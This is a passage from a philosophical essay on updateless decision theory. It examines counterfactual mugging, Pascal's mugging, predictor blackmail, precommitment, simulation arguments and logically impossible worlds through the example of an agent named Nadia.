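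*Caring about possible people in far Worlds* starts from a more familiar concern, for a child one has not yet had. It argues that this child is a possible person and that it would be monstrous not to care about one's child, then extends the concern to people in worlds with no causal connection to ours. But this example gives only weak support for caring about excluded worlds. While Nadia might still become a mother, worlds with the child in them are open, and caring about the child can just mean wanting its life to go well if it is born, which the actual-world view allows. The relevant comparison is with a child she knows she will never have, and people's feelings about such a child vary a good deal. *Suffering of the nonexistent* defends only the weak claim that moral sympathy should extend beyond what exists, and concedes that many people will find even this absurd.

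### Ignoring which world is actual

An agent that gives no special place to the actual world may seem not to care about the consequences of its acts. *UDT agents as deontologists* describes three ways to understand an updateless agent that has just paid Omega. It may regard every possible world as equally real and see itself as acting in all of them. It may believe that only one world is actual but still care about the others, so that it is glad Omega paid out in a merely possible world. Or it may care only about whether its act in the actual world was right, meaning that it scored highest on a function fixed when the agent was built. The post recommends the third view and compares the agent to a deontologist, who judges acts by rules rather than by their results.

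A commenter asked how the first two pictures differ, other than by a label that the agent puts on one world and then ignores. If the agents in both pictures use the same weights, they will always make the same choices. Someone who thinks existence matters will object that these agents ignore the most important fact about a world. On the preference view, ignoring it is an advantage, because an agent can know what to do without first settling whether Lewis was right.

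Another commenter argued that a decision procedure can care only about things it has access to, and that it has no access to the actual world. This claim is too strong, because Nadia is a physical person, not an abstract procedure, and when she sees tails she learns something about the world she lives in. The question is what she should do with that information.

Commenters also objected that the comparison with a deontologist fits any agent, because whatever an agent maximises can be called "right". One suggested that the agent is closer to a rule utilitarian. That seems a better comparison, because the agent's fixed function adds up the value of what happens in each world. The agent still cares about consequences, but it has given up the special concern that most people have for the consequences they will have to live with.

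### Wishful thinking

If Nadia's weights only measure how much she cares about each world, why not care most about the worlds where everything goes her way? A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* called this the "wishful thinking" prior. He thought that if there were no fact about which world is real, it would be silly to adopt the weights used in science, which include worlds where he gets killed.

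Dai answered that the commenter doesn't do this because he doesn't in fact have those values. He cares about other worlds too and wants to make them better. For the same reason, people don't make themselves happy by deciding to attach infinite value to everything. The commenter asked why he should spend any effort on the difficult worlds when there are infinitely many possible worlds where he gets all he wants. Dai then asked whether he would start putting all his money into lottery tickets if he saw a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai said, he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter admitted that this was a good point.

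People can't choose their values at will, and this is a good reply to the charge that they could pick whatever weights they liked. Someone who began to care more about worlds where she wins just after buying a lottery ticket would have changed her values, not followed them. But the reply doesn't show that anything is wrong with a person who has always had such values. Suppose a $2 ticket has one chance in ten million of winning $1,000,000. The prize adds only ten cents to the ticket's expected value. If Nadia cares a hundred times as much about worlds where she wins as an ordinary person does, the prize adds $10 and she buys the ticket. She loses, buys another and loses again. Losing doesn't change her mind, because she never thought she would win in most worlds, only that the worlds where she loses matter less.

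If Nadia's weights measure belief, she is wrong about how likely she is to win, but if they measure how much she cares about each world, she has unusual values, and the most one can say is that few people share them. The commenter returned to this point, recalling that he had tried wishful thinking as a young man and then experienced failure, which he took as evidence about the kind of world he lived in. Dai argues that rationality still matters under his view because the right decisions depend "in a lawful way" on one's preferences. That gives Nadia a standard for following her values consistently, but not for judging the weights she began with.

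### Caring only about what seems real

The opposite complaint is that people have much less freedom over what they care about than the preference view requires. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says that nobody cares about something without feeling at some level that it is real. This would explain away the Game of Life example. On this view, Nadia's hope for the creatures survives the end of the simulation because she has pictured them so vividly that she half believes in them.

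One reply is that people cry over characters in novels while knowing that those characters never lived. But crying requires no sacrifice, whereas Omega asks for $100. Few readers would pay that much to give a dead heroine a happier ending in a book that nobody will ever write. If fiction is the best example of concern for the unreal, it suggests that this concern is mostly too weak to act on.

A better reply is that even very weak concern for the heads world is enough to justify paying a reliable Omega. Someone who slightly regrets what might have been, and would give up a dollar or two to have made it better, may already care enough. The defender can also accept that people care only about what feels real to them, but argue that this merely describes how their concern arises. On reflection, people might decide that the feeling was irrelevant.

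Neither reply shows that people who lack this concern are making a mistake. The defender of the preference view cannot easily show this, having just said that people's weights are up to their values. The view gives a reason to pay only to people who already want what paying achieves. If Nadia sees the tails result and no longer cares about heads, it recommends that she keep her $100.

### Pascal's mugger

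Worlds with almost no weight can still dominate a decision if enough is at stake in them. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger replies that if there is one chance in 1,000 that he is honest, Pascal should accept a promise of 2,000 times the wallet's value. Pascal answers that the chance of seeing such a large sum is lower still. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal can find no fault with the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

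Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal and he gives the mugger one chance in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) of telling the truth. The offer is then worth 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁸ = 1,000 happy days, a thousand times as much as the wallet. If Pascal had given a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

The actual-world view does not help Pascal, because nothing he has seen rules out a world in which the mugger has magic powers, though that world is very improbable. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply either, because Pascal is not certain what will happen if he pays.

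If weights are beliefs about which world is real, the natural response is Pascal's first one, that bigger promises are less credible. To be safe from every offer, he must lower his probability at least as fast as the promises grow. Weights based on simplicity don't fall that fast, because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, a program of 1,000 bits is more than long enough to specify a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. The number therefore gets a weight of at least about 10⁻³⁰¹, and multiplying it by that weight still leaves an enormous number.

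If weights are beliefs about which real world one is in, Pascal has another answer to a mugger who offers to help a vast number, N, of other people. Only one of the N + 1 people holds the wallet, so before Pascal knows who he is, he has about one chance in N of being the one the others all depend on. That low probability cancels the size of the promise. But it would also make Pascal almost impossible to convince. If the mugger opened the sky and showed him 10¹⁸ people waiting for help, he would still have to think it was probably a trick, unless the evidence favoured the mugger by something like 10¹⁸ to one. The argument also does not directly answer an offer of extra days for Pascal himself.

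Reading the weights as degrees of reality does not change the expected value calculation. In Pascal's mugging, the world where the mugger keeps his promise has a tiny degree of reality, but it contains so many happy days that it can still dominate the total.

The care reading seems to give the wrong reason for Pascal to keep his wallet. On this reading, he can say that 10⁻¹⁵ is how much he cares about worlds where muggers have magic powers, and the mugger can't accuse him of misjudging the odds because he hasn't judged any. But Pascal would be delighted to live in a world where he got 10¹⁸ happy days. He refuses because he thinks the man is lying. Weights seem to be at least partly beliefs for worlds that an agent might still be in, and care is a more plausible reading for worlds that the agent knows it is not in. A small degree of care also doesn't protect Pascal, because if it is fixed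 and above zero, the mugger can overcome it by promising a large enough reward.

### A ceiling on concern

What stops the mugger is a limit on how much any world can matter, however much happens in it. Let B be the limit, measured in happy days, and let a world with N extra happy days have the value

V(N) = B × N / (B + N).

This is very close to N when N is small compared with B, and it approaches B without ever exceeding it when N is very large. The table uses a B of a trillion days (10¹²) and keeps Pascal's weight of 10⁻¹⁵.

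| Days promised | Value of the offer without a limit | Value of the offer with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 0.001 |

With the limit, no promise is worth more than a thousandth of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. But he can still respond to evidence. If the mugger worked a few miracles and the weight rose to 10⁻⁹, the offer of 10¹⁸ days would be worth about 1,000 days, so he would pay.

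A limit also solves a problem that arises without any mugger. Suppose Pascal thinks there are worlds of weight 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in which 2, 4, 8 and so on happy days depend on what he does. Each world contributes one day to the expected value of his act, and since the list never ends, the total is infinite. If two acts both have infinite expected value, he can't say either is better, even when he is only deciding whether to take an umbrella. With a limit, the total can never be more than B.

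Someone who thinks that weights are beliefs can accept all this, since V(N) is a claim about value. But the limit fits especially well with the view that weights measure care, because an agent that already cares more about some worlds than others has less reason to find it strange that its concern for any one of them has a limit.

One of several serious problems is that Pascal becomes nearly indifferent to size once a world is large. If his world already held 10¹⁸ happy days, its value would be within a millionth of the maximum. He would then refuse a two-in-a-million risk of losing everything in exchange for a world a trillion times as large. If he valued days equally without limit, he would accept almost any risk short of certain loss. Many people will think he is right to refuse, but probably not because the extra days are worth so little.

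Another is that each person matters less when there are more people elsewhere. In a world that already has 10¹⁸ happy days, one more adds only about a trillionth as much value as it would in a nearly empty one. This changes how Pascal ranks acts only when he is unsure of the size of his world, since more happy days are always better in a world of known size. Suppose he thinks the universe is equally likely to be nearly empty or to hold 10¹⁸ happy days, and he can either add one happy day if it is nearly empty or add a million if it is full. He should choose the single day, because 0.5 × 1 is far more than 0.5 × 1,000,000 × 10⁻¹². He ends up acting as though the universe were small, because he can make much difference to its value only if it is.

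There must also be a limit on how bad an outcome can be, or the mugger could get the wallet by threatening to torture people instead of offering happy days. Pascal would then have to say that once a world contains enough suffering, further victims make it almost no worse. That is harder to accept than indifference to an extra trillion days of happiness.

Someone also has to choose a value for B, and whether Pascal hands over his wallet depends on that choice. If B were 10¹⁶ instead of 10¹², Pascal would value an offer of 10¹⁸ days at about ten days, given his original weight, and he would hand over the wallet. On the care reading, he doesn't have to justify choosing one figure over the other, any more than he has to justify his other values.

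## Can an agent pay without caring about unactualised worlds?

On the preference view, Nadia gives Omega her $100 because she cares about what happens if the coin lands heads. Someone else might pay because she bound herself years ago to pay in cases like this, or because she suspects that she exists only inside Omega's prediction. If either of these reasons is good enough, an agent can do what UDT recommends and still care only about the actual world.

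Elias Schmied's 2026 post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* uses blackmail as a test case. A near-perfect predictor knows an embarrassing secret about Nadia and threatens to publish it unless she pays him $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. The updateless choice is usually to refuse.

Say that exposure would be as bad for Nadia as losing $1,000. Once the threat arrives, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs her $1,000. But if the blackmailer predicts her correctly with probability q, the two policies are worth the following before any threat:

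Paying if threatened = −100 × q

Refusing if threatened = −1,000 × (1 − q)

At 99% accuracy, a policy of paying loses $99 on average and a policy of refusing loses $10. The better policy depends on how accurate the blackmailer is and how bad exposure would be:

| Probability that the blackmailer is right (q) | Refusing is the better policy if exposure costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | $150 |
| 0.75 | $300 |
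| 0.9 | $900 |
| 0.99 | $9,900 |
| 0.999 | $99,900 |

Schmied notes that FDT is supposed to change what an agent does even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. If the demand is $100, it does so only when exposure would cost between $100 and $150. If exposure would cost less than $100, no agent has a reason to pay.

The hardest version involves an agent that has never thought about blackmail before the threat arrives, or that comes into existence at that moment. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes such an agent as "born into" the problem. A reason that works for Nadia, who has had years to prepare, may not work for this agent.

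### Binding oneself in advance

If Nadia expects to meet the blackmailer next month, even under CDT she should bind herself now to refuse, because the blackmailer will detect the commitment and probably never threaten her. This doesn't require her to care about excluded worlds, because she doesn't yet know whether a threat will come.

An agent can't foresee every problem of this kind, so Schmied proposes covering them all with a single commitment to "always doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to". He calls the study of what this commitment covers "commitment theory". A follower of CDT who makes such a commitment becomes what decision theorists call Son of CDT, and a follower of EDT becomes Son of EDT. The two treat earlier predictions differently, as *Disentangling four motivations* explains.

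Suppose that Omega predicts on Monday what Nadia would do on tails, that she binds herself on Tuesday, and that Omega tosses the coin on Wednesday. Let k be her probability that Omega has predicted she would pay. On Tuesday, her options are worth:

Binding herself to pay = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 × k

Binding herself to refuse = 0.5 × 10,000 × k

If Nadia follows CDT, k is the same in both lines, because nothing she does on Tuesday can affect Monday's prediction. Binding herself to pay would therefore leave her $50 worse off on average than binding herself to refuse, so she won't do it. If she follows EDT and Omega is right 99% of the time, k is 0.99 in the first line and 0.01 in the second, so binding herself to pay is worth $4,900 and binding herself to refuse is worth $50. So when the prediction was made before the agent could bind herself, Son of CDT refuses to pay, while Son of EDT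 pays.

The same thing happens if the blackmailer decided on Monday and any letter will arrive on Wednesday. A follower of CDT thinks that the letter is already either in the post or not, so binding herself to refuse can only hurt her. A follower of EDT treats having bound herself as evidence that there is no letter.

A commenter on Schmied's proposal named Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, objected that Son of CDT is not the same as FDT and loses every race to commit first, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other so that the other has to give way. Schmied replied that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail. Before the commitment, someone who will make it is very similar to someone who will adopt FDT, and only an extraordinary predictor could tell them apart. This is probably true of the predictors people have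 met so far, but Son of CDT still refuses to pay an Omega that made its prediction on Monday.

Another commenter pointed out that the commitment would cover only what the agent learns after making it. If Nadia already knows that the coin landed tails when she first thinks of committing, committing to pay costs her $100 and gains her nothing by the standards of either CDT or EDT. So commitment gives an agent born into the problem no reason to pay Omega or refuse the blackmailer.

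Schmied leaves the exact content of the commitment open, and tells people who worry that they have agreed to something crazy that they can decide later that they never meant it. This makes the commitment easier to make but less useful, because a blackmailer who can predict Nadia can also predict which commitments she will later decide she never made. One reader said he would give up a few hundred dollars to honour a commitment his past self would have made, but would not burn to death for it. A good predictor would know that too, so the reader would benefit from his commitment only when keeping it required a sacrifice he would accept.

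Where the commitment does hold, it explains Nadia's refusal without appealing to other worlds. By keeping it, she cooperates with her past self, who existed in the actual world. She may refuse out of loyalty to that past self, as someone might keep a promise to a friend who has died.

It is less clear whether refusing would also be rational. On Schmied's account, the commitment forces one's future self to be irrational. A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* thought that this gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a better account of what it means. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on the same proposal, distinguished the rational act from the rational algorithm for choosing acts. He thinks CDT is right about the first and FDT about the second, and that Newcomb problems show that the best algorithm doesn't always output the best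 act. He compares this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied answered that defenders of FDT make the stranger claim that the act which looks irrational from where the agent stands is the correct one, and he accepts that claim.

### Resolute and cohesive choice

Some philosophers had already argued that sticking to a plan can be rational even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Suppose Nadia plans to refuse any blackmailer who is right 99% of the time. If she expects to give in once she receives a threat, she should be willing to pay up to $89, the difference between the two policies' average losses, for a device that forces her to refuse. A resolute chooser would save that money, because she would follow the plan without the device on the grounds that it was the best plan when she adopted it.

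Resoluteness helps only someone who has a plan. If Nadia had never heard of predictors before Omega asked for her money, she would have no plan to stick to. She might have planned in general terms to do whatever works out best on average, but that is in effect Schmied's commitment, and it is again unclear whether it covers a coin that has already landed.

Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) removes the need for a plan. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* sums it up as "do as you would have bound yourself to do". Nadia asks what she would have chosen if she could have bound herself before the toss. She would have bound herself to pay, so she pays, even though she never had the chance to bind herself.

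The answer then depends on which earlier point of view counts. Fisher's theory, which evaluates dispositions instead of acts, makes this explicit. A commenter explained to Schmied that, under this theory, an agent asks which disposition an ideally rational agent would adopt with all the information the actual agent had at some "critical point". Nadia should pay Omega if the critical point comes before the toss, and refuse if it comes after she has seen the coin. The commenter suggested that a single disposition for every decision would need a critical point at the beginning of time, and doubted that anyone could work out such a disposition in full.

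An agent born into the problem has no earlier point of view, but it can still use one it never had, such as the weights of an imaginary agent that knows nothing yet. Cohesive choice then requires it to pay Omega and refuse the blackmailer. But the agent needs a reason to obey an imaginary predecessor whose uncertainty it does not share. *Disentangling four motivations* looks for reasons that could move someone who is not already updateless, because choosing updatelessly means, by definition, doing something that looks bad from one's present point of view. Cohesive choice states the updateless rule clearly but doesn't supply such a reason. In that respect, it demands more of the agent than commitment does, since a person who has bound herself at least has an actual past self to be loyal to.

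### Perhaps Nadia is the prediction

Omega might predict what Nadia would do on tails by running a detailed simulation of her being told that the coin landed tails. The simulated woman would have all of Nadia's thoughts, so when Nadia hears "tails", she can't be sure she isn't the simulated one.

Suppose that Omega runs the simulation only when the coin lands heads, that it is perfect, and that a simulated Nadia would want the real one to have the money. Let s be Nadia's probability that she is in the simulation. If she pays, she loses $100 if she is real, and causes Omega to give the real Nadia $10,000 if she is simulated. Then:

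Value of paying = −100 × (1 − s) + 10,000 × s

Refusing is worth 0, so she should pay if s is above about 0.01. In this calculation, the odds that she is simulated, s / (1 − s), replace L, which measured her concern for the heads world. She needs no such concern here. If she may be in a simulation, she does not know that the coin landed tails, so the heads world may be the actual one. Someone who holds the actual-world view can therefore pay. So can a follower of CDT, since the simulated payment causes the prize. The argument works even for an agent born into the problem.

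The suggestion that Nadia might be Omega's simulation changes the case slightly. *Disentangling four motivations* points out that Nesov's Omega is honest, and an Omega that tells a simulated woman "tails" when the coin landed heads has told her something false. If Nadia can rely on what Omega tells her, she isn't the simulation.

The simulation argument is also weaker for blackmail than for Omega's game. Suppose the blackmailer perfectly simulates Nadia receiving the threat and sends a real threat only if the simulated Nadia pays. If Nadia follows CDT and expects to pay, she should expect one simulated threat and one real one, so she might reasonably assign each a probability of 1/2. Refusing in the simulation would save the real Nadia $100, but refusing in reality would cost her $900 more than paying, so she pays. If she instead expects to refuse, she should conclude that she is in the simulation,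 because no real threat would ever reach her. Paying would then bring a real threat, which the real Nadia would refuse at a cost of $1,000, so she refuses. Whichever choice she expects to make, she has reason to make it. The simulation argument therefore gives no reason to change to someone who starts out inclined to pay, unless she also counts evidential dependence and takes her own refusal as a sign that the threat isn't real.

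Another problem is that a detailed simulation takes a lot of computation, so a predictor may use a cruder one. A crude simulation may choose differently from the real person, and it may be so simple that Nadia can tell she isn't it. Omega could also simulate someone who reasons exactly as Nadia does but wants something else. *Disentangling four motivations* describes an agent that wants to maximise paperclips and a simulated version that wants to maximise staplers. Omega would still learn what that way of reasoning leads to, but neither agent would want to benefit the other. This mainly affects followers of CDT, because once the simulated agent has no reason of its own to pay, the link between the two choices doesn't give them a reason either.

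A further question is what s should be. The two best-known rules for reasoning about who one might be are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, an agent reasons as if it were a random member of some class of observers. SIA also favours worlds that contain more observers. Critics have devised Dutch books against CDT combined with SSA and against EDT combined with SIA. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

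*Disentangling four motivations* finds most of the motivation for UDT in this difficulty. An agent that never updates on its own existence does not have to work out how likely it is to be a copy. A commenter replied that the question is not so easily avoided, since anyone who forms beliefs about the world has to ask how likely they would be to observe their own existence in each possible world. Even if the commenter is wrong, the difficulty of these problems is a reason to look for a different theory, and it is not clear that this should influence someone who has received a threat.

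### Being the procedure

FDT's defenders give a different account of where the agent is. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* shows how unusual the theory is. When blackmailed, a follower of CDT asks what would happen if she refused, while a follower of FDT asks what would happen if refusing were the right choice *according to FDT*. If it were, the blackmailer would have foreseen her refusal and probably made no threat.

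Nadia has a reason to ask the second question if she identifies with her algorithm. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is mainly an argument for doing so. People who take this view think "I am an algorithm" rather than "I am a physical object". If Nadia is the procedure that takes in a threat and gives out an answer, then she runs in the blackmailer's head as well as in her own, and her answer there determines whether he makes the threat.

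This needs no detailed simulation, because the blackmailer only has to reproduce the small part of Nadia that makes the decision. But Nadia is also having the experience of reading a threat on a particular morning, and that experience isn't happening in the blackmailer's head. Schmied argues that to get FDT's recommendation this way, she would have to be completely agnostic about whether her own experience is taking place. If she gave any weight to the fact that it is, she would pay more often than FDT recommends. He finds such doubt absurd, and reports that the defenders of FDT he has spoken to don't think the theory needs it.

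A commenter answered that Nadia can be certain of her experience while her decision procedure leaves it out, because her choice needn't depend on everything she believes. That is consistent, and it describes an updateless agent accurately. But a person needs a reason to leave out something she knows, and identifying with the procedure doesn't provide one. The procedure also takes the threat as input, so it can infer that the threat has been made or that someone is considering making it. That leaves the question of which of the two it should care about.

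The intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma is not much evidence for this picture either, because a person who thinks of herself as a physical object can cooperate by following EDT.

Another difficulty, which MacAskill raised, is whether there is any fact about which physical processes run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer that would normally have none. Is it running the same algorithm as an ordinary calculator? A "pragmatic" version of FDT avoids the question. An agent using it goes through these steps:

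1. Work out what CDT recommends, and treat that as the default.
2. Look for processes in the world whose outputs match one's own choices, if necessary after relabelling them. The two calculators match in this sense.
3. For each match, find the policy that would do best if the match were real, and allow for the probability that it is not.
4. Follow the best such policy if it beats the default. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

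Suppose Nadia thinks that the blackmailer's prediction matches her choice with probability p, and that otherwise he will threaten her regardless. If the prediction matches, a policy of refusing means she never receives a threat. Refusing is then worth −1,000 × (1 − p) and paying is worth −100, so refusing is better if p is above 0.9. She can find out whether it is by checking the blackmailer's record, without a theory of what an algorithm is.

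However, this calculation includes worlds in which no threat arrives. If Nadia excludes those worlds because she has already received a threat, refusing is $900 worse than paying, whether or not the match is real. So the pragmatic version defines what counts as dependence, but she still needs a reason to keep the worlds without a threat in the calculation.

### Does refusing need a metaphysics?

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that the missing reason must be a claim about what reality is like. Everyone agrees that people benefit from becoming the kind of person who refuses, but that doesn't justify refusing once the threat has arrived. Schmied thinks refusing then makes sense only on one of the three views from Fiona's case: that refusing affects other branches of reality, that it makes the present reality impossible, or that Nadia is an abstract computation.

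He is sympathetic to such views. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his summary of the post's series, ends with the claim that the metaphysics FDT needs is true. He complains that FDT's defenders leave this metaphysics unstated, so they and their critics argue about the meaning of "rational" when they actually disagree about the world. Soares is an exception, having said that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" is a valid objection to his position, unlike an appeal to guaranteed payoffs.

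Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, is another. Schmied quotes him as justifying his approach partly by "radical uncertainty". He isn't sure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist, or whether he doesn't exist and someone in a real world is thinking about him. Lewis pressed a similar question against his opponents, asking how anyone can know that she is actual. If Nadia takes this question seriously, she can refuse without caring about unactualised worlds, because for all she knows the world with no threat in it is the actual one.

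Schmied considers the objection that every theory of choice involves impossibilities, since an agent comparing two acts must imagine doing the one it won't do. He answers that an agent following an ordinary theory can make either act actual by choosing it. Only a follower of FDT imagines that a choice could make her present situation impossible. This difference is real, but it applies much more to making the present reality impossible than to affecting other branches.

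Several commenters denied that any of this is necessary. One described someone with ordinary views about reality who believes that an act is good if it belongs to the "winningest strategy". Schmied asked how refusing could be the winning strategy for an agent that has just come into existence and is facing a threat, since refusing leaves it worse off. The commenter replied that refusing gives the best results when the agent varies its strategy in its model of the world and works out what would follow. When the agent considers a situation without a threat, the commenter argued, it is modelling the reasoning of the blackmailer, who certainly exists. Another commenter added that people use probability without believing in many universes, and that mathematicians can talk about truth without being Platonists. Schmied answered that this is a matter of degree. He accepted that even probabilities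 are slightly metaphysical, but thought that changing the past or caring about alternate realities is something like a hundred times more metaphysical.

An agent can put a world into a calculation without believing that it exists, as the commenters say and as Nadia did when she bought her ticket. But this only shows that she can calculate the value of refusing from the earlier point of view. She can just as easily calculate it from the present one and get the opposite answer. Calling the first result "winning" assumes that the earlier point of view is the right one. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues more generally that nobody can choose a decision theory by asking which performs best, because what counts as performing well under uncertainty differs between theories.

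So refusing after the threat needs a further reason, but Schmied is wrong to think that it must be metaphysical. The preference view provides a non-metaphysical one. If Nadia prefers that her policy result in a world without threats, and seeing the threat doesn't change that preference, she can refuse whether or not such a world exists. Schmied's only objection to this is his psychological claim about what people can care about. An agent could also accept cohesive choice as a basic rule without further defence. That position is consistent but unlikely to persuade anyone who is tempted by the $900.

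Another commenter argued that poker players already do what refusers do. A good player sometimes has to fold when raising has the higher expected value, because an opponent would adjust to a player who always raised. If she rolls a die to decide and the result is to fold, game theorists will tell her to fold, even in a single game against an alien who will never meet a human again, and nobody asks them to justify this advice with a metaphysical theory. Schmied replied that any academics who gave this advice would be wrong, and that they may be misled because people usually play poker many times.

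The example does not quite work, for a different reason. Refusing the blackmailer costs Nadia $900, whereas following her die costs her nothing on average. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and she has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. She can bet $100 or give up the pot. In equilibrium, she always bets the good hand and bets the worthless one half the time, and her opponent calls half of her bets. Now suppose she has the worthless hand and her die roll means giving up. A bluff would win $100 half the time and lose $100 half the time, so it is worth nothing on average, the same as giving up. Whenever a player randomises in equilibrium, the options she randomises between are equally good, because if one were better, she would always take it.

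Poker does support a weaker point, which is that Nadia has to consider what she would do with the unbeatable hand to decide how often to bluff, even though she can see that she doesn't have it. Her opponent can't see her cards, so his response to this bet in the actual world depends on what he expects her to do with a good hand. She doesn't have to believe in a world where she holds the unbeatable hand. As in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, even someone who gives no weight to excluded worlds can reason this way.

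Game theory doesn't favour refusing to pay a blackmailer. Game theorists can treat the case as a game in which the blackmailer decides whether to make a threat and Nadia then decides whether to pay. If her strategy is to refuse and his is to make no threat, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. Most game theorists would still reject it, because they also require each strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. Refusing doesn't meet this requirement, because it isn't Nadia's best choice once she has received a threat.

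## Can an agent care about worlds that are logically impossible?

When Omega tossed a coin, the heads world was at least possible. Suppose Omega instead uses the 10,000th decimal digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks Nadia for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid had the digit been even. Nesov described this version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to his first post, and it is now usually called logical counterfactual mugging. The digit is 8, so a world in which it is odd is logically impossible.

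Before Nadia works this out, she has no reason to favour either parity, so she gives each a probability of 0.5. As with the coin, a policy of paying is then worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The standard theory cannot represent this stage because, as Barnett notes, it assumes that agents have unlimited computing power, and such an agent would already know every digit.

The calculation also assumes that Omega did not pick an even digit on purpose. A commenter on Nesov's post worried that an Omega who had looked up the digit could reliably extract money this way. Nesov answered that Omega's decision to play does not depend on such things. Nadia needs only a little trust in Omega's fairness for a policy of paying to be worthwhile. If f is her probability that Omega chose the digit fairly, and a cheating Omega always chooses an even one, the policy is worth 4,950 × f − 100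 × (1 − f). This is positive whenever f is above about 0.02.

Now Nadia runs a program and finds that the digit is 8. When she saw the coin, she learned which of two possible worlds she was in. But π has the same digits in every possible world, so the case in which Omega would have paid her is an impossible world, a way things could not be. An agent is logically updateless if it still chooses by the weights it held before it did the calculation.

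### Where the three views part

The actual-world view gives the same verdict as before: Nadia refuses.

The existence view now gives that verdict too. A believer in Lewis's universes could pay on tails because a real woman somewhere sees heads, but no universe contains a woman who correctly finds that this digit is odd. Adding every mathematical structure, as Tegmark does, doesn't change this, since none of them has a different π. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai says that updatelessness about empirical facts fits modal realism, but that it "seemingly makes no sense" to think that all the impossible worlds exist as well. He adds that the early versions of UDT do update on logical facts, and that a later version tried to avoid this without much success.

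A defender of the existence view has one way to argue that Nadia should pay. Perhaps there are possible worlds where Omega made the opposite bet, asking for $100 if the digit is odd and offering the prize if it is even. The digit is even there too, so real people receive $10,000 if Omega predicts that they would pay if asked. If Nadia's choice is linked to that prediction, she should pay as long as those worlds have more than about a hundredth of the weight of her own. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* mentions this possibility but notes that something deterministic may have settled which logical fact the game depends on. If Omega bets the same way in every world with any weight, nobody receives the prize.

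On the remaining view, the preference view, Nadia can pay only if her preferences extend to impossible worlds. She would have to prefer losing $100 if the digit is even and gaining $10,000 if it is odd to getting nothing either way, while knowing that "odd" contradicts arithmetic. *Disentangling four motivations* calls such preferences "nonsensical". *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* finds the conclusion that an agent should have them startling but hard to escape. Anyone who thinks today that the digit is equally likely to be even or odd will want to build an agent that pays later, even with a proof in front of it that the digit is even. To that agent, the request may look like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4, and to pay it would have to keep caring about copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

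Someone who bound herself before calculating can pay without caring about logically impossible worlds. As far as she knew then, either parity was possible, and binding herself was a good bet if her probability for odd was above 1/101. (If she follows CDT, Omega must also make its prediction after she binds herself.) But this works only for facts she was once unsure of and had the chance to make commitments about. *Disentangling four motivations* concludes that there may be no compelling reason to be updateless about logical facts one starts out knowing.

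The table assumes a reliable Omega, and evidential or functional dependence.

| Nadia's position | The coin has landed tails | She has found that the digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Actual-world view | Refuse | Refuse |
| Existence view, if modal realism is true and the weights favour normal cases | Pay | Refuse, unless Omega made the opposite bet elsewhere |
| Preference view | Pay | Pay only if she cares about impossible worlds |
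| Bound herself while still unsure | Pay | Pay |

### A penny for either case

A simple test suggests that people care about impossible worlds. Before Nadia knows the digit, someone offers, for a penny, to protect her family from being killed if it is odd. They then offer her the same protection in case it is even. She will buy both, although she knows that one of the cases is provably impossible.

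But she doesn't know *which* case is impossible. Each penny buys protection against something she thinks has an even chance of happening, so she pays for the same reason people buy insurance. To find out whether she cares about a case she knows is impossible, we would have to make the offer after she has found that the digit is 8. Hardly anyone would then pay even a penny to protect their family in the case where the digit is odd, and Omega asks for much more than that, $100.

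Still, the test somewhat weakens the charge of nonsense. It shows that people can have preferences about a case before anyone has checked whether it is consistent, and they may keep those preferences afterwards. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a conjecture may still wish it were true after a colleague refutes it, and we understand that wish.

A wish of this kind is much harder to turn into a number. The formula for expected utility requires a value for the world where the digit is odd, but supposing that the digit is odd leads to a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that $10,000 is less than $100. Nadia must somehow suppose that the digit is odd and that money still works as usual. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* raised the more basic objection that mathematical statements describe structures, and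 that an agent should care about the structures, not the statements. On that view, Nadia has nothing to care about in this case, because no structure fits the statement that this digit is odd.

### Could Nadia be wrong about the digit?

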